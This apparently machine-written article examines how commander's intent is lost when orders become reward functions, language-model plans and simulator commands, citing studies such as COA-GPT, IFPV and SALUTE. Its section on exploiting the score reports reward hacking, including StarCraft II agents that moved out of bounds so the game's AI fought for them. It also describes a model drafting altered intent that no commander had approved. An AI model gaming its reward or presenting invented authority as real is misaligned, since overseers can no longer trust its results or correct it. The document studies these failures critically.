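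> 15 + 0.9C > 70 + 0.3C, which means C > 55 / 0.6 ≈ 92

A designer who sets C at 100 gets the right decision by a narrow margin, 105 points to 100. The margin depends on the enemy. If the brigade would destroy 16 vehicles and lose 4 by pursuing, with everything else the same, pursuit earns 140 before the crossing, and C must exceed 208. Discounting also raises the threshold. If the crossing comes 50 decisions after the fighting and γ is 0.99, the original threshold of 92 becomes about 152. The brigade's need for the bridge is the same in all three cases. A low C would also favour forces built for pursuit, which would bias any comparison between forces.

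How the agent responds to the destroyed bridge depends on what the designer rewards. If the agent earns points for standing within 100 metres of the bridge's coordinates, it will go to the ruins. If it earns them for getting the brigade across, and its training included wrecked bridges and usable fords, it could learn to look for a ford without anyone writing a rule. It would still have to react to the situation, which the air-strike planners often did not do. In 72 of 105 tests, they chose the same plan for all 200 layouts of a scenario.

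### Exploiting the score

*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) cites a formal definition in which a stand-in reward is "unhackable" if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward. The score for kills and losses doesn't meet this definition, because raising it from 15 to 70 points cuts the chance of a crossing from 0.9 to 0.3. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most practical reward functions are hackable to some degree.

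A well-known military example predates these methods. In 1981 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat used his program Eurisko to design a fleet for Trillion Credit Squadron, a tournament in which players built space fleets on a fixed budget and fought each other. *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981*, a forum post by collins355, lists the winning fleet as 96 ships, 75 of them identical, slow, heavily armoured missile ships built inside small planetoids. *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications* (Housman, 1982), a draft from February of that year, notes that "Rocks" armed with nuclear missiles had won instead of the sleek warships many had expected. Some games had lasted more than 400 turns without a result.

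*Hobby Pages* (2025) describes Lenat's 1982 fleet as almost the opposite, fast and unarmoured but again numerous, although its author could not find the actual list. The organisers asked Lenat not to take part in 1983. Eurisko broke no rules but found that they rewarded fleets their designers had not wanted. The 1981 runner-up had also brought many small, heavily armoured ships, so a human could find this too.

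Learning agents can also exploit the software around a game. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts a 2019 experiment in which researchers trained agents to fight small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. The agents learned to move out of bounds, which caused the game's built-in AI to take over and fight for them. Their rewards rose, and the researchers thought the agents were learning to fight. Goecks and colleagues (2021), in *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence*, report that learning agents sometimes exploit loopholes in military simulators as well. They recommend watching replays of the agent's behaviour, since a rising score can't reveal the problem.

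### Remedies and their limits

A designer could infer C from officers' choices instead of guessing it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) sets out this approach, in which a program learns the reward function from people's judgements. In the bridge example, if an officer prefers holding, C is above 92. Suppose the same officer would pursue if that cut the chance of a crossing only from 0.9 to 0.8. Then 70 + 0.8C exceeds 15 + 0.9C, so C is below 550. Further choices would narrow the range. But the value applies to this crossing, and the next order may have a different purpose. Officers also misjudge intent, as did the company commanders whose choices often failed to match their battalion commander's. An agent can exploit errors in a learned reward just as it can in a handwritten one.

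Corbett proposes learning from the leader's own plan, which a unit has to write anyway. One method would imitate the plan's actions, and another would start from those actions and use the reward to improve them. Corbett had not tested either method. Imitation would copy the leader's route to the bridge without the reason for taking it, and improving on the plan would reintroduce the reward function and its faults.

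A constraint avoids the need for an exchange rate between vehicles and crossings. If every plan must give the brigade at least a 0.8 chance of crossing, the agent holds the bridge no matter how many vehicles it could destroy elsewhere. But if the enemy destroys the bridge, the best remaining plan might be to use the ford, with only a 0.5 chance of crossing. The constraint would rule out that plan, and Company A would stay where it was. Constraints also take many trials to check. Bagci and colleagues calculate that it takes at least 59 missions without a violation to show, with 95% confidence, that a plan breaks a limit no more than 5% of the time.

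The designer could also keep the objectives separate. Goecks and colleagues found it hard to balance a penalty for losses against other goals in a single score. With separate scores, pursuing scores better on kills and holding scores better on losses and the crossing, and a commander can choose between them. An agent that runs hundreds of battles without a commander needs a fixed ranking. Putting the crossing first gives the right answer here, but an agent following a strict ranking would also sacrifice the whole company to raise the chance of a crossing from 0.90 to 0.91.

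## Turning written intent into executable plans

Commanders state their intent in sentences, but a reward function needs numbers. Language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text, offer a way to translate the sentences into numbers. Tambwekar, Dodeja and colleagues tested this in *A Computational Interface to Translate Strategic Intent from Unstructured Language* (2023), using the board game Risk, in which players place troops on a map and fight for territory.

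In the study, 230 people saw maps with two opponents' troops and placed 14 of their own. They then rated six fixed goals from −100 to 100, chose up to eight constraints, and described their strategy in ordinary prose. For the goal "maximize battles", 100 meant fighting as often as possible and −100 as rarely as possible. A typical constraint required the player to have troops on a certain continent. This produced 1,053 descriptions, averaging 99 words, each paired with its writer's own goals and constraints.

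Tambwekar and colleagues trained a small language model to recover the goals and constraints from the description and the troop placements. For each goal, the model had to pick the right fifth of the scale, such as −100 to −60. They tested it on 30 descriptions that were not in its training data, and gave the same task to people recruited online and to ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5 at the time.

| Interpreter | Goals right, out of 6 | Constraints right, out of 8 |
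|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 2.76 | 5.53 |
| People | 1.87 | 4.28 |
| ChatGPT | 2.10 | 3.80 |

Someone who picked fifths of the scale at random would get 1.2 goals right on average, so the human readers did not do much better than chance. This is probably due more to the scale than to the readers. A description can show that a player wants few battles without showing whether the player chose −50 or −70, which fall in different fifths. The trained model had about a thousand examples of how players used the scale, while the human readers had a tutorial and one worked example. The readers were also not officers, so the model's higher score doesn't show that it would read an order better than a military staff.

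The players wrote their descriptions after filling in the ratings, which may have led them to repeat the wording of the goals and made the task easier. The translated strategies never controlled a player, so the study could not measure how much the errors would have hurt a player's results. Players also had no way to record a purpose that matched none of the six goals.

Newer systems continue from the translation to a plan that a simulator can run. They differ in detail, but the work falls into roughly seven steps:

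1. Extract the intent and the stated tasks from the order.
2. Infer tasks that the order leaves unstated but the mission requires.
3. Draft one or more courses of action.
4. Translate each one into the simulator's commands.
5. Check the commands against physical and other limits.
6. Run the plan.
7. Revise it, or choose another, in light of the results.

Each step has only the previous step's output to work from, unless the system also passes along the original order. Without that order, a purpose left out at step 2 is missing from every later step.

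### COA-GPT and its two commands

*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) described an early system that covered most of these steps. Goecks and Waytowich, of the US Army Research Laboratory, built it around GPT-4 Turbo, a language model that newer ones have since surpassed. Its prompt contained the mission, a description of the terrain, the position of every unit and short excerpts from doctrine. The mission was to cross a river by several bridges, destroy all hostile forces and seize an objective called Lion East. It gave no reason for seizing Lion East, so the model was never given the purpose.

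The model output a name for the plan, an overview of the strategy and one command for each unit. The overview had to explain why the plan was feasible, acceptable and suitable. A modified version of the game StarCraft II then executed the commands. A command could only send a unit to a point on the map, fighting any enemy on the way, or send it after a particular enemy unit. Each unit followed its first command for the whole battle.

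The simulator never used the overview, so the reasons in it did not affect the battle, just as the Why had no effect in the Dutch experiment with BML. Neither command could express an order to hold a bridge until the other units had crossed, though a unit sent to a bridge might stay there if it received no other order.

A person could ask COA-GPT to revise its plan. The experiment used two fixed instructions for this. The first told both friendly aviation units to attack the enemy's aviation unit. The second sent only a scout to one of the bridges and most other units towards the enemy's artillery. Goecks and Waytowich treat the revised plans as evidence that COA-GPT followed the commander's intent, but both instructions describe a method. A model could obey them without any information about why the enemy's aircraft or artillery mattered.

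Each plan earned 10 points for every unit that crossed a bridge and every enemy unit destroyed, and lost 10 for every friendly unit lost or sent back across a bridge. None of the listed points were for taking Lion East. Over 50 runs, the best version of COA-GPT scored an average of 3.4% less than a human expert, who could give new commands throughout the battle. This version also lost more units than the other methods. Its advantage was speed, since it produced a plan in seconds, while the best earlier learning agent needed 112,000 simulated battles to train.

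The Army has kept developing the system, and soldiers tried it in a large exercise at Fort Irwin in July 2026. In the Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), the program's manager, Amar Marathe, still lists communicating intent clearly to machines as a major scientific hurdle. Leaders can now direct the software by drawing on a shared map, which should reduce misunderstandings about where a unit is to go but doesn't convey the purpose of the move.

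### Extracting intent from two levels up

*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, by the South Korean researchers Park, Shim and Kim (2026), proposes a fuller treatment of the first two steps. A language model would read the operation order and extract the intent of the next two higher commanders, which for a brigade means the division and corps commanders. This fits the American rule that soldiers two levels down should be able to remember an intent statement.

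The model would also extract the tasks that the order assigns, identify the purpose and infer any unstated tasks. Park and colleagues illustrate the result with an example that happens to be close to the bridge order:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Specified task | Secure an objective area |
| Purpose | Ensure that follow-on forces can manoeuvre |
| Implied task | Secure a route so that the unit can seize the objective |
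| Constraint | A river flowing from east to west |
| End state | Enemy neutralised within the operational area |
| Mission | Secure the objective and ensure that follow-on forces can manoeuvre |

Giving the purpose its own line improves on COA-GPT's prompt, but the other lines leave out part of that purpose. In their text, Park and colleagues say that an implied task can serve the higher commander's intent, the specified task or the unit's own objective. Their table includes only tasks that help accomplish the specified task. A model that followed the table would look for a route to the objective, but might not infer that the unit should keep the road open afterwards for the follow-on forces.

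The end state mentions only the enemy, so it could be met while the follow-on forces were still stuck behind the river. The mission line joins the task to its purpose with "and", which makes the purpose a second task that the planner must also carry out. If the line said "in order to", the planner could replace the original task with anything else that let the follow-on forces through. A careful author could fix these problems in a few minutes, but a model that used the table as a template would probably reproduce them in every order.

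The system would then draft several plans, simulate each against the enemy's most likely plan and compare them by chance of success, expected losses and reliability. Support for the higher commanders' intent would affect the choice only if somebody built it into the definition of success, because it is not a separate criterion. Park and colleagues say mission analysis needs more precision than any other stage, because mistakes there lead to flawed plans. They also want the system to explain its recommendations and leave the decision to a human commander. They propose the design without testing it, so there is no evidence yet of how often a model would extract the right intent.

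### Routes, estimates and plans in IFPV

In *IFPV*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) built and tested a system for the later steps. In their simulation, bombers must destroy a command centre behind several layers of air defence, while fighters escort them and attack the defences. Three language-model agents, called Pathfinder, Analyst and Planner, write the plan, and a rule-based Validator checks it.

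Pathfinder starts from the written mission I and the initial state of the battlefield S₀. It scores possible routes c and keeps the best few:

> C = TopK R(c | I, S₀)

The score R is higher for routes that fit the commander's intent and avoid threats. Analyst then makes three estimates for each route:

> eᵢ = (expected success, expected loss, expected time)

Planner uses the routes C and the full set of estimates E to choose the plan P with the highest overall value V, within the limits K on resources, timing and the logic of the actions:

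> P\* = arg max V(P, E), with G(P) within K

Here G(P) stands for the checks on the plan. If the plan fails one, the Validator returns the error and Planner repairs the plan.

The written mission appears only in Pathfinder's formula. Suppose the mission were to destroy the command centre so that a ground force could advance at dawn. Pathfinder could take the advance into account, but Analyst and Planner would receive routes and estimates that left out the ground force. The formulas are simplified, though, and the agents' prompts may well repeat the mission. The Validator is less likely to catch the omission, because a plan can satisfy every limit on ammunition and timing and still destroy the command centre too late for the ground force.

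The finished plan is a list of actions with times, such as flying to a point or firing a weapon. A simulated weapon with a basic hit probability p₀ and a maximum range R hits a target at distance d with probability

> p = p₀ × (α + β(1 − d/R)), where α + β = 1

The probability is p₀ at zero distance and falls to αp₀ at maximum range. When fighters attack an air-defence unit, the unit fires more slowly and less accurately for a while, which gives the bombers a chance to get through. The fighters attack for this purpose, but the plan records only the action and its time. The planning side cannot replan during a run, so the bombers follow their original plan even if the defenders shoot down the fighters before they attack.

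Huang and colleagues rank plans with a combined score:

> quality = λ₁ × success rate − λ₂ × cost − λ₃ × deviation

The λs are weights. Cost combines aircraft lost and ammunition used. Deviation is the average distance between the aircraft's actual and planned positions, rescaled to fit the formula. In this simulation, aircraft can't choose to leave their planned routes. If they could, the deviation term would penalise a pilot who left the route to achieve the mission's purpose.

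### What a 61% success rate measures

A run succeeds if the attackers destroy the core target, the command centre. Against the strictest of the simulated opponents, the three agents did better than single language models that wrote plans for the same scenarios.

| Author of the plan | Easy setting | Difficult setting | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFPV's agents | 62% | 60% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48% | 50.67% | 49.33% |
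| DeepSeek-V3 | 44% | 53.33% | 48.67% |
| GLM-5 | 26.67% | 0% | 13.33% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 4% | 1.33% | 2.67% |

To find out which agents mattered, Huang and colleagues removed them one at a time and ran the plans against a simpler opponent, labelled No_Brain. The full system succeeded in 86% of runs, compared with 72% for a single model that wrote the plan in one step. In their abstract, they report this difference as a 19.4% improvement, which is relative to the 72%. Removing Pathfinder, the agent that finds routes, lowered the success rate the most, to 65%, compared with 73% without Planner and 77% without Analyst.

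These results are evidence of better routes and coordination, but they don't show that the agents understood a commander's reasons, because every scenario had the same goal. A run counts as a success even if the attackers lose every bomber, although losses reduce the plan's overall score. The simulation tracks only positions, damage, ammunition and events such as hits, so it can't represent a command staff that has already left the building. *WARBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for language models in military decisions, warns that judging plans purely by enemy casualties or ground gained risks repeating old mistakes about attrition.

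The success rate also depends heavily on who is defending. The strictest opponent uses a small language model, which Huang and colleagues trained on recorded battles to predict where aircraft will go. Training gave more weight to bombers than to other aircraft. The opponent uses the predictions to position its defences and distribute its fire. A second opponent used the general-purpose model GLM-5. Here is how the weakest plans, those by Qwen3-Max-Thinking, did in the easy setting:

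| Opponent | Share of runs in which the plans succeeded |
|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 66.67% |
| No_Brain | 6.67% |
| Trained opponent | 4% |

Testing these plans only against GLM-5 would suggest that they usually work, but the GLM-5 figure may rest on very few runs. Huang and colleagues list 100 repetitions, which can't produce a rate of 66.67%, and the average losses, hits and shots in the same row are all multiples of one third. These figures would fit as few as three runs. If the plans' real success rate against GLM-5 were 4%, the chance of two or more successes in three runs would be only about 1 in 200. The difference between the opponents is therefore probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

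Even testing against a strict opponent may not settle which plan is best. Huang and colleagues had a language model, human experts and the simulation each rank seven of the system's plans. The language model placed Plan 2 fourth, but the simulation placed it sixth because the forces following it flew into fire that the opponent had prepared. Plan 7 came last in all three rankings, with a note that it had failed under concentrated fire. But a different table gives Plan 7 the highest success rate of the seven against the trained opponent, at 73.3%. If both tables describe the same plans, at least one table is wrong or the ranking measures something other than success rate.

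### GenWar and the AFSIM simulation

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) uses language models for a narrower job. Its GenWar tool connects them to the Advanced Framework for Simulation, Integration and Modeling (AFSIM), a detailed simulation that the American military uses widely. According to Breaking Defense's *Johns Hopkins is building classified versions of its AI wargaming tools* (2025), a team of specialists often needs a month or more to set up an AFSIM scenario. Kelly Diaz, who works on GenWar, took a week of AFSIM training and still couldn't do anything in it.

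According to Johns Hopkins APL's *Generative AI Wargaming Promises to Accelerate Mission Analysis*, an analyst normally writes a concept of operations for how each platform should behave, codes it into AFSIM and studies the results. With GenWar, players describe their moves in ordinary language, and the software uses a language model to turn the description into a simulation that AFSIM can run, while AFSIM still calculates what happens.

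This arrangement lets AFSIM reject output from the language model that makes no physical sense. Andrew Mara, a manager at APL, gives the example of output in which 16 aircraft have landed on the moon. But AFSIM can't detect when a valid command differs from what the player meant. Suppose a player asks for a patrol to keep the enemy away from a crossing until a brigade is over the river, and the model creates a patrol that ends at 06:00. AFSIM will run the patrol because it is physically possible, even if the brigade hasn't finished crossing by then.

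A player might notice the mistake afterwards. AFCEA's *Next-Gen Lab Uses Advanced AI and Wargaming To Evolve Warfighting Strategies* reports that GenWar can return results within about a minute. Kevin Mather, who leads the project, describes a user who sees that something isn't right in an outcome, rewinds the clock and tries something else. This is probably the best protection against mistranslation in any of these systems, but it works only if the error changes the outcome and somebody is watching. If the brigade crosses on time, nobody will notice that the patrol ended early. Diaz says that three-month to year-long modelling studies work at a much finer level of detail than GenWar does.

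APL also wants the software to infer the motives behind players' actions, by adapting an assistant for fighter pilots that models what the pilot is trying to accomplish. A difference between the inferred motive and the one the player stated could warn of a translation error. But several motives can explain the same move, so a match would be only weak evidence that the translation was correct.

Language models can also summarise the results of a run, which affects how people revise the plan. Zhang and Li (2025), in *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs*, split this work into several rounds and gave the model separate tools for drawing charts and calculating hit rates. Human judges scored the reports on accuracy, completeness, practicality and layout. With the largest model, summaries of repeated trials averaged 7.8 out of 10, compared with 6.0 when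 the model wrote the report in one step. Zhang and Li prompted the model to include average hit rates and the number of completed missions in these summaries. If the system recorded the mission as a task without its purpose, even an accurate report will recommend ways to do the task better.

### When a model writes the intent

Intent can also pass from software to people. In *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Thad Weist, an instructor at the US Army's Command and General Staff College, describes a two-week exercise in which 61 students played the staff of a division crossing a river. One medical service officer with little targeting experience played the corps headquarters above them, so a language model with access to doctrine and the original corps order drafted the corps' daily updates.

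In earlier years, the intelligence and executive summaries rarely exceeded three pages. With the model, they averaged 20 pages and included updated commander's intent. Subordinates are supposed to remember that intent, which may be harder when it is part of such a long document. Weist calls the output high-quality but doesn't measure the quality of the intent statements, and warns that such exercises could produce long but shallow documents.

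A more basic problem is that a model can draft a convincing updated intent when no commander has decided to change the purpose or the end state. Intent should change only after such a decision. The instructors also fed the model's summaries back into it as reference material. If an early summary had slightly altered the corps commander's purpose, the model could have treated the altered version as the original in later summaries.

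*Towards AI-Assisted Generation of Military Training Scenarios* (2025) describes a system that establishes each unit's purpose before drafting the part of an order that explains how units will move. Its controlling program gets the purposes from a separate agent, looks up where the units should be at each time, and then writes the text. This should prevent movements that serve no purpose, but a subordinate can use the purpose only if it also appears in the finished order.

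### The bridge order from text to commands

The bridge order can lose its purpose at any of the seven steps. The outputs below are invented.

| Step | Output that keeps the purpose | Output that loses it |
|---|---|---|
| Extract | Seize the bridge by 06:00 so that the brigade can cross | Seize the bridge by 06:00 and cross |
| Infer | Hold the bridge until the brigade is across; find other crossings | Secure the road to the bridge |
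| Draft | One plan for the bridge and another for the ford | Three routes to the bridge |
| Translate | Hold the bridge until the last vehicle is across | Move to the bridge |
| Check | Can the crossing carry the brigade's vehicles? | Does Company A have enough fuel? |
| Run | Stop when the brigade holds the far bank | Stop when Company A reaches the bridge |
| Revise | Get the brigade across sooner | Reach the bridge sooner |

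Every output in the right-hand column looks reasonable. The first mistake is a single word, but it gives Company A a second task, crossing the river, and removes the brigade from the order. Someone who checked only the final commands would see a company moving to a bridge on time and might find nothing wrong.

When the enemy destroys the bridge, a language model can suggest a ford because its training text covers river crossings. With the earlier methods, someone would have to write a crossing method or train an agent on wrecked bridges. The language model still needs terrain data to find a particular ford and its depth, and it has to be run again to change the plan. COA-GPT's experiment didn't replan, so Company A would have continued towards the bridge's coordinates. IFPV doesn't replan either. Park and colleagues would update the mission analysis as battlefield reports arrive, so their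 design could give the model the news of the destroyed bridge together with the mission's purpose.

The early capture causes more trouble because no task has failed, so the program may have no reason to call the model. The inferred task of holding the bridge until the brigade is across keeps the mission open, and a rule that calls the model whenever a new enemy force appears would then prompt a new plan. The model could suggest sending two platoons forward and keeping one at the bridge. If the program sends the original order with the new report, the model has the information that the brigade still has to cross. If it sends only the report and a list of unfinished tasks from an analysis that left out the order's purpose, the list is empty and the model lacks that information.

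## Supplying doctrine to language models

A language model's training text covers many armies and periods and varies in reliability, so the model's suggestions may not match the doctrine of the force that issued the orders. Developers supply a particular force's doctrine by writing it into the model's instructions, letting the model search the manuals, or training the model further on doctrinal text.

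| Route | What the model receives | How to replace an old edition |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Chosen rules or whole manuals, with every request | Edit the text |
| Retrieval | A few passages that match the question | Replace the file in the search index |
| Further training | Nothing at the time of use, because training has already changed the model's internal numbers | Train the model again |

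Old editions are a growing problem as the Army speeds up its revisions. According to the U.S. Army's *Army adapts doctrine force-wide, integrating drone lessons to achieve ‘drone dominance’*, the service updated FM 3-0, its main operations manual, in March 2025. Army Times' *Army using AI to update doctrine* (2026) reports that doctrine writers have started learning to use generative AI tools to speed up their research and drafting. These tools can also rely on old editions. The U.S. Army's *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force* describes an AI-written question for a doctrine test that was based on an outdated manual. The error came to light only because the user was an expert on the topic.

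### An adjudicator with field manuals

The simplest way to supply doctrine to a language model is to put the rules in its instructions, before the order. The model can then explain the rules, follow them or apply them to the case. But someone has to choose which rules to include, and the model can process only a limited amount of text at once.

*Accelerating Decision-Making*, published in Small Wars Journal in February 2026, describes an Army wargame that used this approach. Thad Weist, the staff college instructor from the previous section, wrote the article with two students, Skyler Kepley and Braxton Musgrove. A language model adjudicated the game by deciding the results of each side's moves. The model's instructions set out its role, responsibilities and procedure, and drew on FM 3-0 and FM 5-0, the manual on planning and running operations.

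The documents included manuals, the operation order and handbooks on both sides' capabilities. The model could process a million tokens at once, or roughly 750,000 words. Uploading the documents whole would have used much of this space, so Weist's team converted most of them into an ontology of concepts and relations. An entry for an artillery battalion, for instance, might link to its guns, their range and a table of their effects. The team describes the conversion only as extracting and structuring the text, so it is unclear whether a rule stayed linked to its exceptions.

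The staff tested two courses of action. For the first, they gave the model a detailed list of every friendly action, and the results favoured the friendly side so consistently that people often had to intervene. For the second, they ran two copies of the model in parallel, one with a detailed list and one with only the main effort and key tasks. The staff found the shorter prompt's results far more realistic.

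Weist's team thinks the extra detail restricted the model's reasoning. But the long list of friendly actions, without an equally long list of enemy actions, could also have skewed the results, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. The team also calls the contents of the short prompt the commander's intent for the turn, although the prompt omits the purpose and end state.

In the third turn, a friendly battalion of three companies had to fix an enemy force of more than five, which means keeping it from moving elsewhere. The model left the battalion at 75% of its strength and the enemy at 40%. The staff thought this too optimistic and asked for the reasoning. The model's explanation cited tables in its reference documents and the full support of aircraft and artillery, whereas the staff had unconsciously assumed that this support would have little effect. They reran the turn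 with weaker support:

| Close air support | Artillery | Friendly strength left |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | Effective | 75% |
| Marginal | Effective | 70% |
| Effective | Marginal | 65% |
| Marginal | Marginal | 55% |

These reruns show only that the results moved in a sensible direction, though the account in Small Wars Journal treats them as proof that the original logic was sound. Nobody compared the results with a combat model or a real battle, and one run per row can't show how much the numbers vary by chance. The dispute was still useful because it exposed the staff's hidden assumption. None of these percentages shows whether the battalion completed its task, since an enemy at 40% strength might still move to where the main attack is coming.

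### Passages without their conditions

Retrieval can cover a much larger library. Software splits the manuals into passages, often of a few hundred words, and indexes them. When a question arrives, the software finds the few passages closest to it in wording or meaning and adds them to the model's prompt. The model can then base its answer on those passages, and a reader can check the answer against the source.

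The main weakness of retrieval is that it can return a passage without the conditions that apply to it. For example, a search about attacking a bridge might return a passage that lists bridges among possible military targets, but miss the legal conditions for attacking one if the manual gives them three pages earlier. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) sets out these conditions for objects that both soldiers and civilians use. The object must make an effective contribution to military action, and its destruction, capture or neutralisation must offer a definite military advantage. Even then, the attacker has to weigh the expected harm to civilians and take precautions.

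The purpose of the operation can also affect whether a condition holds. If the brigade has switched to the ford, destroying the bridge might block an enemy counterattack or gain nothing. The right passage from the manual isn't enough to determine which, so the model also needs the order and the current situation.

A search can also return passages that use the same term differently. NATO defines mission command as "centralised, clear intent with decentralised execution". *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* notes that other writers replace "intent" with "planning" or "control". A model working from centralised intent could let Company A go to the ford on its own initiative, while one working from centralised control might make it wait for permission. The American and Australian definitions of commander's intent could cause a similar problem.

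Labelling every passage with its force and edition would help. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a set of test questions based on military doctrine, similarly attributes each question to a single primary source, which prevents a question from mixing authorities that might justify different answers.

### TRACLM and its exam questions

Further training removes the need to search doctrinal text. Training the model to predict the next word of that text, or to answer questions about it, adjusts the model's weights so that doctrinal language becomes more likely. The model can then use military terms and abbreviations without looking them up, which is convenient on a classified network, but it can't reliably identify the passage behind an answer.

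The US Army tried this early with a series of models called TRACLM. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (Ruiz and Sell, 2024) describes collecting more than 4,300 public Army documents with over 80 million tokens, about 80 times what the wargame adjudicator could process at once. The collection, which Ruiz and Sell call Army doctrine and related publications, drew only about 27% of its text from doctrine publications, field manuals and lower-level techniques manuals, and another 20% from regulations.

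They built three versions and tested them on 577 multiple-choice questions from military courses:

| Model | Main training | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| TRACLM v1 | Almost raw Army text | 31% |
| TRACLM v2 | Cleaner Army text, then general questions and answers | 58% |
| TRACLM v3 | About 500,000 questions and answers based on Army text, plus general ones | 70% |
| Llama 3 8B | No special Army training | 73% |

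Each version of TRACLM also started from a different base model, so the improvement can't be attributed to doctrine alone. Llama 3, a general-purpose model of similar size, did slightly better without this training. Some of the questions came from online study guides that contained outdated test material, so a model could have lost marks for giving the current answer.

One sample answer shows how hard small errors are to spot. Asked about sustainment, the Army's term for supply and other support, TRACLM v3 listed seven of the eight principles correctly but gave "awareness" instead of "integration". Ruiz and Sell present the answer as a success. A follow-up question concerned an armoured brigade that was advancing away from its support area and needed fuel and ammunition. TRACLM chose anticipation as the most important principle, which was a sensible application of doctrine despite the earlier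 error.

### SALUTE's four kinds of doctrinal question

In September 2026 a team from Korea University and the defence company Hanwha Systems published a larger effort. Park, In and colleagues (2026), in *SALUTE*, trained a small model on 8,119 documents from the US Army, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force and Department of War. (This is a different Park from the one who designed the planning system in the previous section.)

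The training had three stages. The model first learned from the documents. It then trained on about 255,000 questions and answers, roughly a third based on doctrine and the rest on defence news. Finally, it learned to prefer good answers to plausible but flawed ones. Some of the flawed answers left out an important condition, so this stage addressed one of the problems with retrieved passages.

The team may have handled editions less well. It removed tables of contents, reference lists and other front and back matter before training. Manuals usually print their date and the edition they replace in the front matter, so the model may have learned old and new rules without the information needed to tell them apart.

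To test the result, Park and colleagues held back 1,200 passages and generated questions from them. Half of the passages were doctrinal and fell into four categories. The percentages below are for four-option multiple-choice questions. Qwen3-8B is a general-purpose version of the model that the team started from.

| Category | Example of what it covers | Questions | Qwen3-8B | SALUTE's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
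| Concept | Why "dynamic target" is not a correct doctrinal term | 114 | 74% | 86% |
| Role or purpose | Why a unit, role or doctrine exists | 149 | 79% | 87% |
| Process or structure | The six steps of dynamic targeting | 215 | 73% | 80% |
| Condition or constraint | When an Army airfield may serve as a bad-weather alternate for foreign aircraft | 170 | 71% | 81% |

Training helped in every category. The model did better on purposes than on conditions, but with so few questions, a gap of about seven points could easily be chance. The purposes are also standing ones, so a model can state why armies have reconnaissance units without having any information about why a particular unit is at a particular river.

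Across all the questions, including those on news, SALUTE's model got 86% right and GPT-5 got 92%. GPT-5 is a much stronger general-purpose model, though newer ones have overtaken it. It also had an advantage because the team used it to decide which questions were clear enough to keep. Even so, the result suggests that a small, specially trained model is most attractive when a force can't run a large one.

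The team also compared training with retrieval. Letting Qwen3-8B search the documents raised its score from 77% to 81%, still below the trained model's 86%, and made each answer about ten times slower. But to keep the test fair, the team left the passages on which the questions were based out of the search index, since the trained model hadn't learned from them either. A real headquarters would index the whole manual, so the comparison probably understates how useful retrieval would be there.

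### Reciting, applying and departing

Using doctrine involves three abilities, and a model that has one of them may lack the others.

| Ability | Question about the bridge order | Tests that measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Reciting doctrine | What should a subordinate consider before departing from a plan? | SALUTE, and TRACLM's exam for the most part |
| Applying it to a case | The bridge is down and the radio works. What should Company A do first? | *MA-Bench* |
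| Knowing when to depart from it | Doctrine calls for a survey of the ford, but the enemy will arrive before the survey ends. Should the company cross anyway? | None of these |

SALUTE's questions deliberately test only the first ability. The team told its question-writing model to avoid hypothetical scenarios and to ask only what a passage could answer. This makes the answers easier to check, but it rules out most questions about applying doctrine. Questions about conditions cover exceptions, but only those already written down.

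*MA-Bench* (2026) tests more directly whether a model can apply doctrine. Each scenario gives the model ten to twelve staff documents about an invented crisis, such as intelligence summaries, legal annexes and the commander's initial guidance. The documents leave important judgements unstated. Another model grades the resulting plan using an expert-written scoring guide, with JP 5-0, the American joint planning manual, as the standard. The model being tested may have learned the manual in training, but it still has to work out what the documents imply.

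Departing from doctrine is harder to test because the correct answer is not in the manual. Some doctrine explicitly requires judgement. In a foreword quoted in *Army publishes doctrinal primer on the profession of arms* (Stenson, 2025), General Randy George writes that a new field manual "requires judgment in application". A model can learn to repeat that phrase without acquiring the judgement. On a sample SALUTE question about why a culture of blemish-free records harms an army, the trained model received full marks for explaining that it discourages initiative and calculated risks. This answer is not evidence that the model would take such a risk at the ford if it commanded Company A.

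### Whose judgement is in the doctrine?

Doctrine also contains moral and legal judgements. American planners, for example, have used a non-combatant casualty value, the number of civilian deaths they expect from a strike. If the value exceeds a set threshold, the Secretary of Defense or the President must approve the strike. Drinkall stresses that these thresholds vary with the theatre, period and mission. A model that learned a threshold from old documents could apply a judgement made for one war to the plans for another.

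Drinkall's earlier, unpublished essay *Delegated Doctrine* describes the broader worry. It argues that command should uphold a nation's values as well as win its wars, and that a model's training data and design contain assumptions about such values. Busy commanders may accept the model's proposed courses of action without noticing these assumptions, especially when it gives fluent reasons. The armed force then delegates part of its moral reasoning to the model without having decided to. *Controlling Command* (Giordano and Annett, 2026) similarly warns that an illusion of precision and neutrality can hide moral disengagement.

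Drinkall tested three models, all now old, in 90 simulated crises. LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini-2.5. Half of the 30 available actions involved force, which may have made every model more aggressive. But the models had the same options, so the difference between them still supports Drinkall's conclusion that choosing a model also means choosing a level of legal and moral risk. The models were off-the-shelf, so the experiment provides little evidence about judgements that come from doctrine. It does suggest that developers will be adding doctrine to models that already have their own tendencies.

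One reply is that human judgement in the moment is not obviously better. Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* argues that a system designed around doctrine, rules of engagement and ethical constraints can apply them more consistently than one person under pressure. Few decisions that a person makes in three seconds under fire leave a record of the moral weights behind them. Engelsberg Ideas' *Drone warfare with a moral code* argues that software can make those weights explicit and record them, so that other people can challenge and improve them.

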